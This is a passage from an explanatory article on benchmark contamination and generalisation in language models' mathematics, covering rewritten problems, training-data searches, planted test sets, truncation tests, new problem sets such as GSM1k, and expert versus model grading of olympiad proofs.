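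Hard edits lowered every model's score, and o1-mini lost about as much on the training part (15 points) as on the test part (17 points). Developers may have trained it on both parts, or the edited problems may be harder. Greater difficulty certainly explains part of the drop, because the instructions for hard edits called for problems that need deeper understanding and harder skills. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these edits make the problems more complex to solve. Common edits included raising the degree of a polynomial and making a number too large for trial and error.

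Reading the wrong answers helps to separate the two causes. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. With so few errors, the true share for o1-mini could be from about 20% to 60%. One problem asked for the smallest solution of an equation, but in 5 of 20 attempts o1-mini gave both 10 and 13, as if it were answering the original problem, which asks for all solutions. Deciding that such an error comes from memory takes judgement, since a person who misread the question might give the same answer.

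### Telling memorisation from difficulty

If a model's score drops after problems are rewritten, its success depended on something the rewriting changed. To test whether the model did better on the originals because they were familiar, a researcher can make the same edits to new problems that no model has been trained on. Suppose the score falls from 90% to 80% on the published problems and from 85% to 77% on the new ones. About eight of the ten points are due to the edit, and at most two to the familiarity of the published problems. The new problems should match the published ones in topic and difficulty, because a score near 100% or 0% has little room to change.

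Some causes of a drop are easier to remove before testing the models. A benchmark builder can draw new numbers with the same spread of digits as the originals, or let the model use a calculator. For edits that change the reasoning, the builder can randomly assign one version of each problem to people who have seen neither. If they find the edited problems just as easy, a model's drop needs an explanation other than added difficulty. None of these experiments included this human comparison.

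The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the original problems in its training data and one without, and compare how much accuracy each loses after the edits. Huang and colleagues instead placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which takes less computing. This helped nearly all models with simple edits. With hard edits, it corrected 24% to 40% of the larger commercial models' errors but misled them on other problems that they had previously solved, and most models gained less than five points overall. Evidently, a familiar solution can do harm when it no longer applies. The experiment does not show how often solutions seen in training mislead models in the same way.

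A score that does not drop is also hard to interpret. The model may have learned the method from a semantic duplicate, a training problem with different wording but the same solution. It may then solve every version with new names and numbers, so simple edits cannot distinguish it from a model that worked out the method itself.

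## Checking how far test questions are from the training data

A semantic duplicate can help a model only if it is in the training data, and most developers keep that data secret. Benchmark builders therefore usually judge how likely a question is to be out-of-distribution (OOD) from indirect signs, such as unusual notation. A few developers publish their data, which lets researchers search it. Researchers can also control the training data themselves, either by planting test questions in it or by choosing a training set before writing the test.

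### The reasons behind the GHOSTS codes

Frieder and colleagues give one reason for each of their three OOD codes, but they did not check any of the three against a body of text.

The reason for expecting D1 to be new to ChatGPT is that its integrals were online in Polish notation, so ChatGPT was unlikely to have seen them in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians usually use for formulas. This makes an exact copy of the prompt unlikely. But converting an integral to LaTeX also makes it look more like ordinary training text, and the integral of 2048 + 32x³ needs only a rule found in calculus textbooks. A better reason to expect novelty is that a program generated the integrals at random. The longer a random expression is, the less likely anyone is to have written it before.

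The content of a test question can also be familiar to a model even when the wording is new. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's report on two language models, describes Chinese translations of MATH-500 problems found in candidate training data. Some also asked for a different quantity, such as the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. These versions shared almost no word sequences with the English problems, but a model trained on them could still have learned the answers. The developers removed them before training.

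The reason for D2 concerns the published solution more than the question. It also covers only the solutions in Engel's book, and other sources may contain longer solutions to the same problems.

The claim that D3 is far from the training data is somewhat better supported. An expert wrote its 78 spoken-style prompts instead of taking them from a source, so exact copies are unlikely. However, only the wording is unusual, and it has probably become less unusual because developers now train models on large collections of chat prompts.

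### Searching open training data

When the data is public, the simplest check is to search it for the test question. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an index that can find any string of characters in 46 terabytes of internet text within seconds. To check a question, their program takes every 50-character stretch that starts at a new word and calculates the share that occur in the text. A question is "clean" if the share is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% to 80%, and "dirty" from 80% up. They found non-trivial contamination in 12 of 24 benchmarks from various fields. Most of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer.

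The method reliably detects copies but can miss reworded questions. Fifty characters are about eight English words, so replacing one word in every eight would bring the share close to zero without changing the problem.

Even so, exact matching finds many MATH problems in training data. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) searched the full training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for a 15-word run from the middle of each MATH-500 problem. Of the 346 problems that were long enough, 183 (52.9%) had a match. A 25-word run is very unlikely to match by chance, yet 77 of the 219 problems long enough for that test (35.2%) had a match. In a large collection of general web pages, only 8.1% of problems had a 15-word match and 6.8% had a 25-word match, so most of the copies came from collections of mathematical text.

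To find reworded problems, researchers compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two lists a and b, it is a·b / (|a||b|). Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, but for the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

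A high similarity may mean only that two texts share a topic, so a language model then checks whether one text in each pair is a duplicate of the other. Checking every possible pair would take far too much computation, since 1,000 test items and a billion training passages make a trillion pairs. The model therefore checks only the pairs that a faster method has selected, and any duplicates that method misses go undetected.

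### Semantic duplicates in the data of Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues applied this two-step search to the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from 2025 (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026). They looked for duplicates of questions from four benchmarks in a random 1% of the text from its first stage of training and in all of its fine-tuning data. The benchmarks were MBPP (short Python tasks), CodeForces (programming contest problems), ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) and MuSR (long stories, here murder mysteries with two suspects).

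One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, for example turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of lists it has not finished unpacking. The researchers found a training example that does the same job with a function that calls itself on every inner list. The code looks different, but anyone who had learned either solution could do the task.

Gemini 3 Flash compared each MBPP and CodeForces item with the 100 most similar passages in each of five training datasets. The stronger Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the pairs that Flash had marked as duplicates. Every MBPP item and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate.

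Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the data and the first judge missed some duplicates. On 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one task contained the other. But false alarms raise the figures. The first judge marked up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates, and one such error is enough for a problem with 500 candidates to count as duplicated. If 0.3% of unrelated pairs had passed both judges, errors alone would have given about three-quarters of the problems a duplicate. The MBPP result is much more reliable, because about 40% of the pairs sampled from the most similar 0.1% were duplicates, far more than the judge's errors could produce.

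The researchers then ran the duplicates through the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (matching 50-character strings) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (matching runs of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 (full procedure) | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (full procedure) | 0.78% | 0.04% |
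| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5%. A developer's statement that it has removed test questions from the training data is therefore weak evidence that semantic duplicates are gone. Even exact copies can remain. At least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set was in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a program rewards correct answers. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

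### What duplicates do to scores

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on them at a realistic rate. For MBPP, 40% of the most similar 0.1% of passages were duplicates, which gives a rate of 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates in 10,000 training examples for each test item. They applied this rate to MuSR because they had found no natural duplicates of its questions in Olmo 3's data.

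They took 125 of the 250 murder mysteries and generated four new stories for each, keeping the logic that identifies the murderer. One model trained on these 500 stories and 9,500 ordinary examples, and a control model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples. The table shows how far the first model was ahead of the control after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Lead on the 125 duplicated mysteries | Lead on the other 125 |
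|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The right-hand column is more surprising, because the models had trained on no duplicates of those mysteries. Checking each test item for duplicates would not reveal this advantage. Olmo leads partly because the control model's score on the other mysteries fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during the second half of training. Also, a twentieth of the training examples were murder mysteries in the benchmark's format. In natural data, one passage may duplicate several test items, so the total share could be smaller.

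The gains from duplicates might just come from practice with similar material. To test this, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate passages whose embeddings were most similar to those of the test questions. Its MuSR score went from 66.0% to 68.6% with passages from one dataset and to 65.3% with passages from another, while duplicates raised it to about 86%. This comparison is weak, because the closest passages had a similarity of only about 0.4 and contained nothing like a MuSR problem. MBPP has much closer neighbours, and its score rose from 46.4% to 48.8% with non-duplicates and to 53.6% with duplicates of other items, each with a standard error of about 3.5 points. On ZebraLogic, similar passages lowered the score from 36.9% to 22.9%, but duplicates didn't help much either.

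Embedding distance alone is therefore a poor measure of how likely a question is to be OOD. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, between 15% and 40% were not duplicates. The same problem is likely in mathematics. The hard edit of the round-table problem, described earlier, changes only a few words, so its embedding is probably close to the original's, even though the original method no longer works. A Chinese translation that asks for a different quantity may be further from the original but still need the same solution.

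Easier CodeForces problems had duplicates more often than harder ones. If the same is true of mathematics problems, difficulty and familiarity are confounded even in a benchmark that contains only ordinary prompts. A model's lower score on hard problems would then partly reflect less exposure to them in training. To separate the effects of difficulty and familiarity, a benchmark builder needs familiar and unfamiliar problems at the same level of difficulty.

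All four benchmarks test programming or logic, so applying these results to mathematics is an inference. The translated problems in the Nemotron report are direct evidence that semantic duplicates of mathematics questions exist, but the report doesn't include a count.

### Planting MATH in the training data

Searching the training data shows what a model could have learned, but not how much it gained from seeing the test questions. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the gain directly in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training models from scratch on web text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models were tiny by current standards, with 34 to 344 million parameters.

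Adding up to 10 copies of the MATH test set to the training data made almost no difference to the share of problems solved, but adding around 100 copies raised it to nearly 100%. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 copies made up about 20% of the smallest model's data and 2% of the largest model's. Even so, the larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

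Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the probability that a model assigned to the words of the reference solutions. This finer measure reacted much earlier. With a single copy in the training data, almost every model predicted these solutions better than clean models would with any amount of training compute, according to the trend fitted to the clean models. This conclusion extrapolates a long way from small models, but it suggests that a benchmark score can stay flat while contamination is already affecting the model.

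The models had memorized the text of the solutions without learning how to solve the problems. When the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, even for models trained on 316 copies. The benefit did spread to new items in the MuSR experiment, but there Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned much larger models that could already solve many of the mysteries, and they used new stories with worked reasoning instead of repeating one text. Schaeffer's small models had almost no mathematical ability to build on.

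Scores depended heavily on sampling temperature. At temperature 0, a model always outputs the token it considers most probable. At temperature 1, it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the tiny scores of models with few or no copies, but it cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. If each token has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting every token right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, for a 100-token solution and under 2% for a 400-token solution. The real models became more certain as a solution went on, so their accuracy did not always fall this steeply with length. In the largest model, with 316 copies, the higher temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on short solutions and by almost 100% on 400-token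 solutions.

A benchmark builder could therefore run a model at both temperatures and treat an unusually large drop as a warning. This may not work for current models, because they can often recover from a wrong token by reasoning.

Further training may also make a contaminated model look less contaminated. Extra training on fresh text weakened the effect of contamination. Fine-tuning on the MATH training set improved predictions of the test solutions for models trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set, but worsened them for models trained on more, apparently because those models forgot some of what they had memorised.

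### Asking a model to finish the question

Outsiders can test for memorised questions without seeing the training data. In the truncated-question test, a researcher gives a model the first part of a benchmark problem and checks whether it produces the rest word for word. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this test on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the MATH-500 problem exactly with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question.

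The table shows how often two models completed a question exactly from its first 60%.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva-Math | 0.4% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, against 2.4% for Llama. Mathematical skill can't easily explain the completions, because it should also have helped on the two newest sets, where the results were zero. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) later reported that Qwen3 models often answered MATH-500 questions after seeing only the first 80% of each, but did far worse on AIME 2025. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise concluded that Qwen3-8B had memorised test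 questions. It also counted Minerva-Math as contaminated, but the near-zero result in the table doesn't support this.

The main dispute is about what this contamination explains. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points even when the rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Wu and colleagues argue that the random rewards merely helped the model retrieve memorised answers. To test this, they generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, and found that only correct rewards steadily improved performance.

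But besides being new, those problems differ from MATH because they are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and the researchers had to give partial credit for near misses. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) accepts that some of the test data leaked but argues that a model can be strong at a task without having seen the test, and that this strength influences the effect of random rewards. Gupta and Joshi list a third explanation, that a side effect of the training algorithm strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in code. They consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and training settings.

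Anand checked how reliable the test itself is by auditing seven open models, with 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026 as a control. Three of the models may have seen the 2025 problems, but none could have seen those from 2026. Many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m + n", which a model can guess. When given 80% of each question, the models completed 8.6% of the AIME questions exactly, and 6.2% of those from 2026. When given 40% or 60%, they completed none. Anand's results therefore support the 54.6% figure, which was based on giving models 60% of each question and counting only exact matches.

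A looser criterion, which accepts completions that largely overlap with the original, is less reliable. By this criterion, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to remember 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. To remove guessable endings, Anand discounted problems that models from other families could also complete well. After this correction, 11.4% of all MATH-500 problems remained for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and at most 1.6% for any model outside the Qwen2.5 family.

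The test can also miss contamination. DeepSeek made one of the seven models by further training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 54.6% of the questions, but the resulting model completed only 2.6%. It may have lost the exact wording while keeping some of the advantage from contamination, as in the fine-tuning experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues. A model that had learned only from semantic duplicates would have no exact wording to recall. Failure to complete a question is therefore weak evidence that the question is new to the model, although exact completion of a long remainder is good evidence that the model has seen it.

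### Choosing the training set first

A researcher who trains a model on a chosen set of problems can test it on problems that differ from the training set in a known way. *OMEGA*, by Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), does this with 40 programs, each of which generates one type of problem at several levels of complexity. The problems cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic. The benchmark distinguishes three kinds of generalisation.

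**Harder instances.** The model trains on small problems and is tested on larger ones of the same type. In one type, the model counts the paths across a grid that move only right or up and avoid blocked cells. The number of paths to a cell is the number to the cell on its left plus the number to the cell below. In Sun, Hu and colleagues' 4 × 4 example, which has four blocked cells, this rule gives one path. A larger grid requires more of the same additions.

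**Combined-skills questions** require the model to use two skills together after practising them separately. In training, it finds the greatest common divisor of 21385 and 2961, which is 329, and, in a different problem, the roots of a cubic polynomial. In the test, it has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factorise as (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

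A test problem can look like the training problems but need a new approach because the practised method is far too slow. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. The test asks for the number of n-letter words when there are n − 1 copies each of three letters. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use one letter n times, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

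Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. The training carried over best to harder instances, but how much it helped varied by type of problem. On logic puzzles, training on the two lowest levels raised accuracy by 61 points at those levels and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the corresponding gains were 31 and 8 points. For highest common factors, training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%.

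Training raised accuracy on one type of polygon problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but accuracy on problems that required two skills at once usually improved little or not at all. The largest gains for pairs of skills were 7.5 and 15 points.

On problems that needed a new approach, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points on one set, but only because the old method still worked on the simpler problems in that set. In another set, about matrix rank, training raised accuracy by 56 points on the familiar problems and lowered it by 30 points on the new ones.

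These results concern a small model and short training runs. They also don't fully separate novelty from difficulty, since a combined problem may be harder than either of its parts for any solver. Training a second copy of the model on combined problems would show how well it does once they are familiar. The design also doesn't control for what Qwen had learned before the experiment. Before any of the experiment's training, Qwen already solved 70% of the matrix problems that supposedly needed a new approach, so that approach was probably not new to it.

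Researchers can also use OMEGA as an ordinary benchmark, without training a model first. In 2025, Sun, Hu and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four did well on the simplest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero on the most complex ones. Arithmetic errors were one cause. On matrix problems, DeepSeek-R1 also guessed more at the highest level of complexity, where it devoted less than 40% of its reasoning to calculation, compared with about 65% at the lowest level.

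Some later models have done better than others of similar size. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on that family of models, gives these scores.

| Model | OMEGA score |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 53.4% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Think | 50.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 50.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 47.7% |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 38.9% |

The score typically varies by about 0.6 points between runs, so most of these differences are larger than chance would produce. All six are open models from 2025, and their scores don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do. The scores are also weaker evidence about novelty than the training experiments, because each model had its own training data. A developer could even have used OMEGA's published generators to produce training problems.

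## Results on newly written problems and expert-graded proofs

A model's training data cannot contain a question written after the data was collected. This is true even if the developer keeps the data secret. But the data can still contain a semantic duplicate of the question, because problem writers reuse methods that have worked before and contests use much the same kind of problem every year.

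A problem's recent date is also less reliable evidence than it used to be that a model hasn't seen the solution. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 research problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. For 55 of them, the published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics. Later models from the same line may in effect have seen the solution, so the researchers exclude these problems for those models. They also tested seven AI agents on 40 solved problems. Without web access, no agent solved more than seven problems. With it, the best agent solved 27, and agents nearly always fetched the published solution first.

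### A new set of grade-school problems

The cleanest experiment on novelty is in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K as closely as possible. Since the two sets have the same question type and about the same difficulty, a model that does worse on GSM1k probably got part of its GSM8K score because GSM8K is public.

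The writers worked without language models. To write a problem with a given number of steps, they first looked at three GSM8K problems of about that length. A second person solved the new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. This check left 1,419 of 2,108 problems, and a quality review left 1,375. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, so the researchers dropped another 170 to match the answer sizes. This should largely avoid the trouble with bigger numbers that affected GSM-Symbolic.

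Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. First, 19 people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem from groups that also held four GSM8K problems. They succeeded in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts, which is consistent with the 20% expected from guessing. Next, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. A sample this small could easily miss a difference of a tenth, but the result suggests that GSM1k is, if anything, slightly easier. Discarding problems that the second person got wrong may have removed some of the harder ones. Finally, two old models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, though the models are too weak for this to mean much.

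The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 percentage points. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems at almost every size and release, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

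The leading developers may have filtered their data more carefully, or a strong enough model may no longer benefit from having seen such easy problems. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Contamination does not explain all of the drops either. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, which should be higher if the model has trained on it. Models with larger drops tended to assign the text a higher probability, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their public training data and showed hardly any drop. A version of Mistral 7B trained with step-by-step feedback had one of the largest drops but showed little sign of having memorised the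 text. Developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose which version of a model to release by its benchmark score. The gap between GSM8K and GSM1k measures the combined effect of contamination and these practices.

Zhang and colleagues kept the GSM1k problems private but promised to publish them by June 2025. Models trained after that may have these problems in their training data too.

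### New contest problems

Mathematics contests supply new problems every year at no cost to benchmark builders. *MathArena* (2025) used 162 problems from seven contests held in 2025 to test more than 50 models, and found signs of contamination in older benchmarks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the project has since grown to include proofs, research questions and formal proofs in Lean.

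The 2026 short-answer contests are already saturated. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, lists the scores MathArena had published by 18 September 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on AIME 2026, and they scored 98.5% and 95.5% respectively on HMMT February 2026. Both models came out after these contests, so the problems may have been in their training data. Contest problems are certain to be new only to models whose developers had finished collecting training data before the contest.

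MathArena also keeps a much harder set called Apex. In August 2025, its organisers tried problems from that year's major high-school contests on the leading models and kept the 12 that none of them could solve. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 80.2% on these problems and Opus 4.8 scored 81.3%.

### Expert grades for the 2025 USA olympiad

Scores on final-answer contests are little evidence of whether a model can write a proof. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the six proof problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), starting within hours of their release. They eventually tested 11 models, with four attempts at each problem. Four graders, all former national olympiad team members or finalists in team selection, wrote a marking scheme. Two of the four independently graded each problem on the usual scale of 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42.

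The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points (30%). Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, at a time when leading models rivalled the best human contestants on AIME. The top four models earned most of their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. DeepSeek-R1's result is less reliable evidence than the others because that version was released two months after the problems became public.

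Flawed logic was the most common error. Models also declared crucial steps trivial, or checked a few small cases and assumed that the pattern would continue. That habit often works when only the final number counts. Problem 5 asks for all values of k with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number qualifies, but then put only the number 2 in a box as its final answer, probably because of practice with final-answer questions.

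Petrov and colleagues also had three models grade the proofs, using the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of grading. The table shows average totals out of 42 for five of the models that wrote proofs.

| Author of the proofs | Experts | Claude 3.7 as grader | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
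| o3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 11.1 |

QwQ would have come first if o3-mini had done the grading. The grades from o4-mini were closer to the experts' but favoured models from OpenAI, its developer.

A second group of experts graded the same six problems for IMO-Bench, the set of olympiad benchmarks by Luong and colleagues, and got quite different results.

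| Model | Petrov and colleagues | Luong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| o3 | 21.7% | 52.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.0% | 23.8% |

Luong and colleagues graded one attempt per problem instead of four, so their scores should vary more by chance. But in the first study, DeepSeek-R1 solved Problem 1 perfectly in all four attempts, so a single unlucky attempt can hardly explain its zero on that problem in their grading. The prompts, the settings or the graders must have made a difference, and six proofs are too few to rank models reliably.

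### Answers and proofs from 2025 to 2026

IMO-Bench contains 400 short-answer problems, 30 basic proof problems and 30 advanced ones. As noted earlier, the ranking of Grok 4 and GPT-5 reversed between short answers and proofs. Results for other 2025 models show how large the gap between short-answer and proof performance was.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
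| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold version) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.8% | 33.3% | 5.2% |

The advanced set consists of five complete olympiad papers, so presumably a third of its problems are easy, a third medium and a third hard by olympiad standards. Of the short-answer problems, 32% are easy, 32% medium, 29% hard and the rest below olympiad level. The advanced proofs are therefore only slightly harder by this measure, and most of the gap must have other causes. One is that a model can guess a short answer. Problem selection may also matter, since many of the hardest olympiad problems have no short answer.

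Twelve of the 30 advanced problems come from recent competitions, six of them reworded. Olympiad medallists wrote the other 18 from scratch. Grok 4 Heavy scored 76.2% on the six USAMO 2025 problems and 11.1% on the 18 new ones. The gold version of Deep Think scored 69.0% and 61.1% on the same two sets, and GPT-5 scored 19.0% and 15.9%. The new problems may be harder, but if that alone explained Grok's drop, the other two models' scores should have fallen more than they did. Luong and colleagues suspect that Grok 4 Heavy and some other models had overfitted to published problems.

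By spring 2026, the best models had closed the gap at olympiad level. The next table uses results from *Beyond Benchmarks*. Its short-answer column appears to average scores on AIME 2026, HMMT 2026 and the two Apex sets, which makes it a fairly hard comparison.

| Model | Short answers | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 74.4% |
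| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

Of the top two models, GPT-5.4 is the more convincing case because it came out on 17 March 2026, the month of the contest, so there was hardly time to train it on the problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* contrasts its 95% with a score just below 5% for the best model released before USAMO 2025. The lower figure evidently leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Petrov and colleagues count among the earlier models. The rise from Gemini's 24.5% is smaller but still very large. The organisers of another contest, the Putnam, confirmed the progress when they graded several AI submissions in 2025. The best, a DeepSeek model within a larger proof-writing system, scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human contestants.

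The other five models in the table still scored 11 to 31 points lower on proofs than on short answers. The gap is also large for research-level mathematics. GPT-5.5 answered 83.6% of the June 2026 questions in ArXivMath, MathArena's set of short-answer questions drawn from recent papers, and Opus 4.8 answered 70.0%. On *TCSAlgBench*, the same two models proved 18.1% and 4.5% of the results, even with five runs and ten rounds of discussion between a prover and a verifier in each. The two benchmarks differ in subject and scoring, so this comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from having to write a proof.

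### How well graders agree

All the proof scores depend on how far one grader would agree with another. Exact agreement is a poor guide on a scale of 0 to 7, because it treats a gap of one point the same as a gap of seven. Researchers often use the quadratic weighted kappa instead:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the two grades) / (average squared gap if the grades were paired at random).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose one grader gives four proofs 7, 0, 6 and 1 points, and another gives them 7, 1, 7 and 0. The squared gaps are 0, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. Pairing each of the first grader's marks with each of the second's gives an average squared gap of 20. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.75/20 = 0.96, although the graders gave the same mark to only one of the four proofs.

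Two experts graded solutions with planted errors for Ospanov and colleagues, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.76. One method brings a model's grades closer to the experts' by having the model write a defence of each of the eight possible grades and then repeatedly rate how fair the defences are, with more ratings for the promising grades. Its kappa was 26.4% higher than that of the best existing grader.

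Agreement is lower for graduate mathematics. In *GTBench*, two experts had a Cohen's kappa, a related measure, of 0.77 on one set of graph theory proofs, but only 0.48 when the models were told to reason step by step. The model grader's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, so it agreed with them about as well as some of them agreed with each other. Gonzalez and colleagues reduced the effect of such disagreements by assigning two experts to each problem whenever possible and using a third to settle differences. Their six-step scale runs from 0 to 1 and separates a fundamental failure of logic (0.25) from a lapse in presentation (0.9).

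Model graders are much better at estimating average scores than at grading single proofs. When Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines, its average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on basic proofs and 0.93 on advanced ones. In a separate test, models sorted 1,000 single proofs into four categories without either aid, and the most accurate model got 54.0% right, compared with about 25% for guessing. Many of the errors on individual proofs cancel out when scores are averaged over 30 problems.

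For USAMO 2026, MathArena combined the scores of three model graders and had people review every result. For three of the models evaluated, the final scores were within 0.6 points of the combined scores. However, the reviewers started from the graders' scores, as in the second check of the GHOSTS ratings, so they may have been slow to change them. The individual graders still differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66.1%, while GPT-5.4 gave it 47.0%, the same as its score after review.

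Grayzel found that when proofs were graded only as pass or fail, the best cheap open models agreed with human verdicts as well as leading models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

### Research questions with known answers

Contests are saturated, so some mathematicians have turned to their own research for harder questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 questions that 49 mathematicians wrote between 1 April and 15 May 2026, most of them at a three-day workshop. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess, such as a number or a polynomial. One example is to count the permutations of 20 elements that avoid two given patterns and have exactly 30 inversions. The questions build on published work, and none is an open problem.

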